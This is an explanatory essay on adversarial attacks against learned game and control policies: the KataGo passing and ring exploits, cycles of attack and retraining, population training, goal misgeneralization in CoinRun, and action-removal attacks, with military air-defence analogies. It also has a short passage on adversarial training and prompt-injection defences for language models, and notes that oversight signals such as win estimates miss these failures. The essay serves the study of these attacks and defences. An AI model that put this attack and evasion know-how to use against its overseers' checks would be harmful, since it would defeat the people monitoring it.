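The adversary's own search builds a tree of possible continuations. At its own turns, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated result of the positions already examined after that move, and p is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, and n is the number of those that follow this move. The second term raises the score of moves that the search has explored little, and α sets the size of the increase.

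Ordinary self-play search chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule as its own, assuming that the opponent wants to win and judges positions the same way. At KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead draws a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives, so it can find lines of play that would be foolish against a sensible opponent but work against KataGo. This model leaves out KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating that search in full, but this multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's number of search visits, and the simpler model was usually good enough.

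### Passing too early

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its stones and the areas it has enclosed.

Human players normally agree at the end which stray stones would be captured and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in this experiment, the program instead removed stray stones only from areas so secure that their owner could pass every turn without losing them. In any other area, a single enemy stone could prevent the owner from scoring the empty points around it.

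The first adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo surrounded those stones and had an overwhelming position, but it passed before making the few moves that would have made the position safe. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost most of its points because of the scattered stones. The adversary used 600 visits and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took about 20 processor-days, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

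In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before it lost by 86. It lost under the rules that were most common in its training, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style play, so it had little reason to pass as a person might, expecting to settle the stray stones by agreement. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because self-play had produced no similar positions.

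A little search stopped the attack. The adversary's win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and the adversary could not exploit it at 32. Wang and colleagues also patched KataGo with a rule that forbade it to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the patched program won every game against the adversary. However, the patch created a new flaw. In Go there are stand-offs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. The patched KataGo could not pass and had to move. Another adversary later learned to set up such stand-offs, and it beat the patched program but not the original.

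### The ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The adversary first places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo is likely to dominate. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, which the adversary surrounds from outside. For much of this time KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing some of the stones around it, but it usually plays elsewhere until rescue is impossible. The adversary then captures the whole ring, which is often large enough to decide the game. A Go expert on the team judged that a human would easily see and avoid the trap.

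The ring attack succeeded against KataGo with search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing patch | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with the passing patch | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits throughout. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo lost most of those games even though it examined more than 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary, a search that takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware.

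KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A person supervising KataGo by watching that number would have seen no reason to step in until it was too late.

More search helps KataGo against the ring, but slowly. Wang and colleagues returned to KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had since trained against stronger search and learned to secure its win further ahead of the capture. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the older games. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million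 visits, and it chose a losing move in all five. Search uses the network's estimates to decide which continuations to explore, so when the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends few visits on the moves that would show otherwise.

The ring adversary took about 2,223 processor-days to train, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching deeply. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

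The adversary was still bad at Go, and a novice on the team beat it. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on an online Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about beginner level. It planned as if its human opponents would move like KataGo, which may have hurt its play, but the team doubts that a better model of people would have helped much.

### Opponents the attacker could not query

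Few attackers would be able to query a military policy at will, so it matters whether an adversary trained against one policy can beat others. Wang and colleagues ran the ring adversary, without further training, against two other Go programs that play better than humans. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a serious disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

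Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after studying the adversary's games and learning to build the ring without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone outside the team, the strongest program available on its server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

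Pelrine probably succeeded where the adversary mostly failed because he had learned a plan that he could adjust as each program replied, instead of a set of responses to KataGo. Most of the effort therefore went into the first attack, which took millions of queries and years of processor time. Later attackers needed some game records and skill at Go.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study motivated by robots that work around people, gives similar evidence from outside board games. Attacks trained on one victim also worked on others, so an attacker could potentially train without access to the real target.

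The Go results suggest that keeping a military policy secret protects it less than it seems to. A rival might train its own version with public methods, find a weakness in it, and test whether the real system shares that weakness. But Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all learned the same game in similar ways, whereas two air-defence policies from different countries would have different sensors, weapons and simulated enemies. We can't tell from these results how many weaknesses those policies would share.

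An attacker can also get closer to the target than a substitute allows. Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker who sees only a program's chosen actions can query it repeatedly to estimate the probability it gives each action, or train an imitation of it. An attack built on an imitation will generally be weaker than one built on the original. Wang and colleagues cite a study that used tens of millions of time steps to imitate simulated robots, and they expect Go would need more. No armed force would give a rival that many engagements to observe. A drone captured with its software intact would be a far better source, since the attacker might get the policy's weights as well as its outputs.

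### Strange play that nobody had optimised

Some of the control experiments come closer to the case of a confused rival, who would not play a million games to find a weakness. Gleave and colleagues tested the victim policies against a robot that moved at random and one that did not move. These opponents won less than 1% of matches in sumo and in the running contest, but as many as 30% to 50% of matches in some penalty shoot-outs. The random robot produced signals inside the victim's network that were nearly as unusual as those the adversary produced. Unfamiliarity alone was therefore not enough to defeat most of the victims.

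Wang and colleagues wrote four simple opponents to test KataGo, including one that placed stones at random and one that placed them at random along the edge of the board. An older version of KataGo without search lost every game to both. It became much harder to beat with as few as 4 visits of search. With the passing patch it no longer lost to either, which suggests that random play had been triggering the passing flaw. The newest version without search still lost 45% of its games as Black to the edge player, though usually because White receives 6.5 points for moving second.

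Meaningless behaviour sometimes makes a policy that can play at a professional level fail completely, but it usually doesn't. These experiments also measure failure only by who wins, so the runner that got past a motionless blocker counts as a success. In a crisis, an opposing pilot might stop manoeuvring to show that he isn't attacking, and a policy that "won" by shooting him down would have made a terrible mistake.

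### What the attackers had that a rival might lack

All these attackers could practise in the same environment where they would later compete. A Go board, for example, is the same in a simulator as in a match. Someone attacking an air-defence policy would also need an accurate simulator of the radars, guns and weather. An attack that depends on small details of the victim's input, as the fallen blocker's seems to, might fail on the battlefield because the simulator differs from it. An attack that works as a general plan, like the ring, is more likely to succeed there.

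The adversaries could also practise without consequences. They lost thousands of games before they won any, and nobody was hurt or warned. A rival that tested odd flight patterns against real defences would lose aircraft and reveal what it was trying to do. It might still learn something from a few cautious approaches, but they would give it far less practice than a million games.

Keeping the victim's policy fixed also helped the attackers. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually stop changing a model after testing it, so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. Armed forces therefore face a dilemma, because a fixed policy can be tested properly but also gives an attacker a fixed target. Frequent updates would make some attacks less effective. The passing adversary, for example, was so specialised in the newest KataGo that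 it won only about 22% of games against an older version. But updates would not necessarily remove a weakness like the ring, which KataGo shared with several other programs.

A weakness in a frozen program can also go unnoticed for a long time. KataGo's first version appeared in 2019, and professionals and amateurs used it widely to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attack.

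The victims in these three studies are also a narrow sample. Nearly all were neural networks trained by self-play, and the attackers also used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Hand-written rules and language models used for planning could fail in different ways, so attacks on Go programs are weak evidence of how they would fail. The win rates in the table are also a few years old and describe KataGo before December 2022, when its developers began retraining it on ring positions.

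## Experiments that tried to train the weakness away

After Wang and colleagues disclosed the ring attack, KataGo's creator, David Wu, changed the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. Playing these games out gave the network a chance to learn how such positions end. Wu later added ring positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

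The change needed several hundred million training steps to have much effect, but it did stop the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wang's team then resumed training the ring adversary against the repaired KataGo of May 2023. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original adversary against the unrepaired program. The extra training took 1,155 processor-days, about half the computation used for the original attack.

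The resumed training was an adaptive attack, meaning one developed against a system after its defence is in place. Tseng's team, which included several of the people who had found the ring, made adaptive attacks on three defences. The team estimated that training KataGo up to mid-2022 took 21,681 processor-days. Wang and colleagues had used a lower bound of 15,881, so the percentages below are not directly comparable with theirs.

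### Seeded positions

Wu made the first attempt at a defence by training KataGo on ring positions. By December 2023 this training had gone on for a year, and the original ring adversary could no longer beat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 1,098 processor-days, and it won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, so the adversary had to specialise.

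To look for a different weakness, the team trained another adversary, starting from an early copy of the original saved before it discovered the ring. The new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the team considers KataGo superhuman. KataGo would give away two stones for no benefit, apparently to capture one back. But Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary arranged the stones so that this rule blocked the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that should have died then survived. One of KataGo's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the network had the information it needed.

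The "gift attack" did not work well against deeper search. Wu later found that older versions of KataGo also misjudged the gift positions, so the flaw probably predated the repair.

*Positional adversarial training*, the team's web page on these attacks, describes how Kellin Pelrine, its Go expert, tried to copy them by hand. He made the gift work against KataGo without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He won with the new ring at 512 visits after more than twenty failed attempts.

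In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary against the newest network for 293 processor-days. It learned to build a bigger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped because of the cost. Pelrine copied this version's strategy too and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

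### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer could also try to find the next attack before anyone else does. Tseng and colleagues started with the unrepaired KataGo of 2022 and the original ring adversary, and trained each in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its general skill. Once KataGo's results stopped improving, the team trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the new KataGo until the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its training budget.

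With 256 visits, KataGo soon beat each adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the earlier ones. Yet it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries played Go very badly. In the first round, the team kept training for more than four times as long as the win rate took to level off, hoping to reach 100%, but KataGo never did.

The final KataGo could beat the first eight adversaries. The ninth, trained against this final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained another adversary from the early copy that had not yet discovered the ring, without practice against the intermediate versions. It found its own kind of ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

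When KataGo used 16 visits or more, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries won few games against the versions they had trained to beat. A developer who stopped at one of those rounds might have thought the weakness was gone. But the ninth adversary beat every version from every round, even at 4,096 visits. The team thinks the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining a poor attack. Timbers and colleagues' early attacks on AlphaZero were misleading in the same way.

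The repair also made KataGo weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired program won 66% of its games against the version trained through all nine rounds. An armed force that made the same trade would have a policy that handled known tricks better but did worse against a conventional opponent.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails when the group is large and loops back on itself. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compare distant parts of the board directly. If local processing was the cause, a transformer should have been much harder to beat this way.

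Tseng and colleagues trained a Go-playing transformer from scratch by self-play, using 563 processor-days. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of the best humans. *Vision transformer*, their page on this experiment, reports that it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other to Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner opening that was a known weakness of earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had fixed that weakness with hand-made training positions, which the transformer's training lacked. Li lost a rematch in which he agreed to avoid the opening.

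The original ring adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The type of network therefore wasn't the cause, although the team does not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The team considers self-play training a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of judging positions may never explore situations that both sides misjudge.

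### Why stopping one attack is cheap

Over the nine rounds, training used 5,114 processor-days for the adversaries and 282 for the defender, about 18 to 1. The fourth adversary trained for 1,195 processor-days, and KataGo then needed only 12 to learn to beat it. The adversary has to discover a mistake by playing many games against a strong opponent that searches before each move. Once it has found one, every game it plays gives the defender examples of the mistake and its consequences.

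Repairing a policy takes this little effort only when somebody has already found the attack. A developer who wants to be ready for the next attack has to search for it too, and so does the attacker's work as well as its own. Tseng and colleagues found that these searches, rather than the repairs, limited how many rounds they could run.

KataGo also learned less from each repair than a person would have. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. These differences are subtle to a human player, who can usually beat any of the rings by capturing the group inside before the ring is lost. What KataGo learned from one ring did not carry over smoothly to the next. If rings varied in only ten ways, with two options each, there would be 1,024 kinds, and nine adversaries that each settled on one kind would expose the network to very few of them.

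The team's results give the win rates and the training costs. Each share counts all the training behind the adversary, including that of the earlier adversaries it started from:

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, unrepaired | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
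| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is so large because the transformer had little training and because the adversary's total includes the compute used for the original attack. The adversary's further training took about 409 processor-days, less than the transformer's own training.

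The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of games against the unrepaired program even at 10 million visits, while no adversary in the table won more than 56% against a repaired KataGo at 65,536 visits. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, reports that the new attacks took more computing to find than an attack on an undefended KataGo. The fresh adversary is the best evidence for this. After 1,401 processor-days it had almost no success at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary, once it could beat KataGo at low search, soon learned to beat it at high search.

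However, the extra protection depended on search. Against the nine-round KataGo at 256 visits, the fresh adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 processor-days, sooner than the original adversary had reached that win rate against the unrepaired program. A Go program can spend a minute on a move, but Palmas's air-defence policy has to assign four guns every tenth of a second and does not search ahead at all. The low-visit results, which show much less benefit from the repairs, are probably the better guide for a policy like that.

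*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes the same cycle of attack and repair in other fields. Defences are made in response to particular attacks and usually do little to stop different ones, so an attacker needs to find only one undefended route. In a crisis, a rival might use a new attack once, when it matters most, and retraining could help only in a later crisis.

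### Training against a population

If the trouble comes from a policy practising against copies of itself, a developer could change the practice opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest several methods that might find something like the ring during training and remove it, but they tested none of them.

DeepMind used one such method, league training, for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. The league stores frozen copies of many policies and contains three kinds of learner. The main agents, which are the policies the developers intend to use, play against themselves and the stored copies, and they play more often against the copies they have the most trouble beating. One rule gives each copy a weight of (1 − w)², where w is the share of games the main agent wins against it. A copy that the main agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01 and one that it beats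 half the time has a weight of 0.25, so the main agent plays the second copy 25 times as often.

The other learners are exploiters, which work much like the adversaries in the Go experiments. A main exploiter trains only against the current main agents and needn't be good against anyone else. A league exploiter trains against the whole store to find weaknesses that all the policies share. Once an exploiter wins often enough or runs out of time, the software adds a frozen copy of it to the store, and the main agents must learn to beat it. The software also resets exploiters to an early policy that imitates human players, so that they don't just refine their last attack. Tseng's fresh adversary started from an early copy for a similar reason.

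Policy-space response oracles, another population method, uses the game theory from earlier in a more direct way. It repeats four steps:

1. Play every stored policy of one side against every stored policy of the other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Calculate an equilibrium of the small game in which each player may only choose a policy from the table.
3. Train a new policy for each side as a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture.
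4. Add the new policies to the store and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the store contains only rock. The best response is paper. In the game with rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once the store contains all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each move equally often, and no response can gain anything against it. The method has therefore solved the game after adding two policies, whereas fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.1 after ten versions.

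The guarantee depends on step 3 finding a true best response, which reinforcement learning may miss in a large game. If no learner discovers the ring, the table will contain no policy that uses it, and the method will stop at a mixture that is still exploitable.

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, took a different route and needs no store of opponents. In Stratego, players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces, and Tseng and colleagues note that its game tree is 10^175 times larger than that of Go. Ordinary self-play tends to circle in such games. DeepNash changes the rewards to stop this. Let x and y be the two players' current policies, and let ρ and σ be fixed reference policies for each of them. When the first player makes move a and the second makes move b, the first player's reward changes from r to

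r′ = r − η log[x(a) / ρ(a)] + η log[y(b) / σ(b)]

The second player receives −r′, so the game is still zero-sum. The first log term lowers the player's reward for making a move more likely than its reference policy does, and η sets the strength of this penalty. With the penalty, the two policies converge instead of cycling. They then become the new references, and training starts again. If each stage runs until the policies converge, the sequence approaches an equilibrium of the original game. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first references favoured rock, each stage would finish closer to the even mix than the one before. The final policy itself approaches equilibrium, so an air force could install a single network without losing the guarantee. With neural networks, however, each stage is only approximate.

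These methods can find only what the simulator contains. In the game with the missing move, a league of exploiters would never discover the rival's move 3. The league would also contain no confused or conciliatory rivals, because every exploiter trains to win.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two ways to widen the search. MAESTRO chooses practice opponents and environments together, because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments. MADRID searches for situations in which a given policy fails without training an attacker, which could reduce the amount of training that limited Tseng's nine rounds. Both methods still need somebody to build the environments they search.

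### A fighting game

*FightLadder* (2024) tested learned policies in the arcade game Street Fighter. It first used a curriculum to train a policy that consistently beat the game's built-in computer players with a range of characters. For the two-player game, it trained policies with several widely used multi-agent algorithms, rated them in matches against each other, and then tested how easily a new opponent could exploit them.

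Human players could exploit every one of these policies, and so could new opponents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against a single fixed policy. The ratings could show which policy was stronger, but even the strongest could be exploited.

Street Fighter is fast and has a small arena, so it is closer to a dogfight than Go is. But the result covers mainly one game, and it does not show that multi-agent training can never work. More training might have reduced the exploitability, and Rudolph and colleagues found signs of this in their small games. The result does show that a policy trained with a theoretically better algorithm still needs to be tested by attacking it.

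### Does scale help?

KataGo offers some evidence on whether more training would solve the problem. Between the 2022 network and that of May 2024, the total computing used to train the program nearly doubled, from 21,681 processor-days to 41,511. The adversary's total rose by about two-thirds, from 2,223 to 3,671, so its share of KataGo's fell only from 10% to 9%. The later adversary won less often, so an equally successful attack would have taken more computing. But most of KataGo's extra training was ordinary self-play, which does little to reveal the weakness, so these figures are weak evidence of what the same computing could achieve if the developers used it all for defence.

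Another way to scale is to search more before each move. Tseng and colleagues gave KataGo more search and compared how fast its results improved against the adversaries and against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. KataGo needed more search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome the copy. Extra search helped much more against the gift and the fresh adversary.

Recent work on language models also finds that training against attackers helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports training a model alongside a second model that attacked it. The success rate of one type of adaptive attack fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and that of another from 61.6% to 25.3%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that its defence cut the average success rate across six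 adaptive attacks from about 32% to 2.9% on one model and from about 14% to 3.75% on another.

The second study also measured attackers' effort. On the smaller model, successful attacks needed a median of 19 rounds of optimisation, about 1.7 times the 11 needed against an earlier defence. This is only a rough measure of effort, because a round means something different for each type of attack and the median leaves out failed attacks. It cannot be converted into a ratio of attack to defence computing like the 18 to 1 in Go. The two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, are also far too small to show whether the largest models are easier to defend.

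*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tested something closer to a military system. It ran eight rounds of attack and defence on the software of a simulated self-driving car and a simulated walking robot, with five attackers against one defender in each round. Language-model agents rewrote the attacking and defending code between rounds, and nobody retrained the robot's policy. In the walking-robot study, the attackers had begun to target the new defence itself by the fifth and sixth rounds, much as an adversary learned to exploit the patch for KataGo's passing flaw. Some attacks still broke the defence when it adapted. With only one run for each robot, the study can't show how often this would happen.

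KataGo's website reports that the main training run began using transformers for self-play in August 2026, and that the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and the site reports no tests against newly trained adversaries. Such ratings would not have revealed the ring weakness in 2022 either, because both players would have had it.

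## Experiments that changed the environment or the rules

The attacks on KataGo trained an opponent to exploit it without changing the game. Other experiments kept a policy's task the same but moved an object, renumbered a computer network or removed some of the policy's moves. The researchers usually did not search for the most damaging change, so most of these experiments are better evidence of how policies handle situations that happened to be missing from training than of how they handle a clever enemy.

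### How many levels an agent needs

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. Levels differ in their layout, their graphics, and where and when enemies and objects appear. The agent sees the screen as a small image and chooses among 15 actions.

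For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, each for 200 million steps, and then tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap. Larger networks also did better on new levels.

Another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues showed that progress in training can be misleading. Agents played the levels in a fixed order, always starting with the first and moving on after each success. In most games they became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels came in a random order instead, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general about the game. An armed force that trained a policy on a few dozen recorded incidents might likewise get one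 that handles those incidents but has learned little that applies to others.

The figure of 10,000 applies to these games and can't be used to work out how many simulated attacks an air-defence policy needs. Palmas's simulator generates a new attack every time, so his policy was probably trained on enough of them to pass this kind of test. But Procgen's new levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so an agent that does well on them may still have learned the wrong thing.

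### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that it could reach.

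The agent still ran, jumped and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, and going right seems to be easier than looking for a coin.

A test that only counts coins can miss this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. An examiner who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent was mediocre at collecting coins, when it was good at running but did not pursue coins.

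The network's prediction of its reward would not have revealed the problem either. Langosco and colleagues found that this prediction was highest at the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no significant difference to it. When they changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it, the agent did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the predicted reward was highest just before it. The part of the network that chose moves had learned to go right, and the part that predicted reward had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

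Other games produced the same kind of mistake:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

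In CoinRun, performance improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and a larger share helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. The maze agent, however, kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

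In the earlier example of a game with a missing move, adding the rival's move to 3 to 5% of the simulated rounds had no effect, because holding fire led to worse results in all the others. In an ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is at the end, so going for it does not hurt the agent's results. A few levels with the coin elsewhere can therefore determine which goal the agent learns. A small number of examples might likewise teach a policy to spare airliners if its sensors could identify them reliably. That number might not be enough if sparing airliners also meant letting some disguised attackers through. In both cases, the simulator's designers would have to think of including airliners.

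### Losing skill and keeping it for the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. It can lose its skill, and so get stuck or act aimlessly, or it can keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal. They call the second failure goal misgeneralization.

To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. In one, the agent is trying to reach some goal R. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d and has no goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is

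p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

where η is how likely each goal or rule seemed beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested this method on computer-generated paths across a grid of 20 by 20 squares. When a path went straight to where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-seeking agent had produced it, the same as for a path to the right place. When a path wandered at random, the probability was about 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals, which would be very hard to write for a weapon system. Langosco and colleagues also say that it doesn't naturally fit situations with several agents, which would include any military crisis.

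"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. Palmas's air-defence simulator shows how this could happen to an armed system. Every object in it is an explosive drone coming from the same direction, so "stop explosive drones" and "hit whatever comes from that direction" would earn the same reward, just as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall did. If a rescue helicopter then approached from that direction, a policy that had lost its skill might swing its guns around and miss. A policy that had kept its skill and learned the second goal would track the helicopter and shoot it down.

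The officer in charge would also have less warning than if the gun pointed at nothing, because a gun that follows an aircraft smoothly appears to be working properly. Such a policy would score highly on an acceptance test that measures how many targets the guns hit.

Loss of skill could still be worse in a war that has already started, because the guns might let a real attack through. In a crisis that could still end peacefully, one accurate shot at the wrong aircraft may do more harm than a dozen misses, and making the policy more skilful doesn't help prevent that shot. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves and fail in a new level. Training on 10,000 levels removes that failure, but the agent can still competently pursue the wrong goal.

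### Taking moves away

A policy can also lose some of its options, for example because a gun jams, an ally closes its airspace, or its own government forbids a type of attack during a crisis. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) tested how much such losses affect agents trained by self-play. Unlike the other experiments described here, this one included an attacker that looked for the most damaging change, so it allows a direct comparison between losing options by chance and losing those an attacker chooses.

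The attacker is a learning program that can remove one of the victim's legal moves at each decision, but must leave at least one. The victim has no information that the attacker exists. Kujur had the victim play 500 hands or games, updated the attacker once, and repeated this 20 to 25 times. Most of the tests used small versions of poker. The table shows the victim's average result per hand in four of them. A "situation" is a combination of cards and bets that the victim can distinguish from the others.

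| Situations the victim can face | No removal | Random removal | Chosen removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Kujur calculates that chosen removal was between 2.2 and 4.8 times as damaging as random removal, and that the ratio grew with the size of the game. These ratios don't subtract what the victim lost when it had all its moves. Subtracting that first gives ratios of about 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, from the smallest game to the largest. Nearly all the growth comes between the two smallest games, so the table doesn't show that the ratio would keep growing in larger ones. In a separate check on the smallest game, Kujur made the random attacker interfere in exactly as many situations as the learned one, and chosen removal was still about 2.2 times as damaging.

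The attacker does best by concentrating on certain moments. If the victim reaches a situation h with probability ρ(h), forcing it to play a worse move there costs roughly

ρ(h) × [value of the best move in h − value of the forced move in h]

For example, a decision that comes up in one game in ten, with 5 points at stake, accounts for an average loss of 0.5 points per game. One that comes up in nine games out of ten, with 0.1 points at stake, accounts for an average loss of 0.09. Much of the effort in random removal goes to decisions of the second type.

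Two games on small grids gave mixed results. In one, the victim had to reach a goal before a predator caught it. With all its moves available, it scored 0.70 on average. Permanently removing the move "up" made no difference (0.71), because the victim found another way round. Random removal reduced the score to 0.04, and chosen removal reduced it to −0.58. In the other game, where two players competed for resources, chosen removal was only slightly worse for the victim than random removal.

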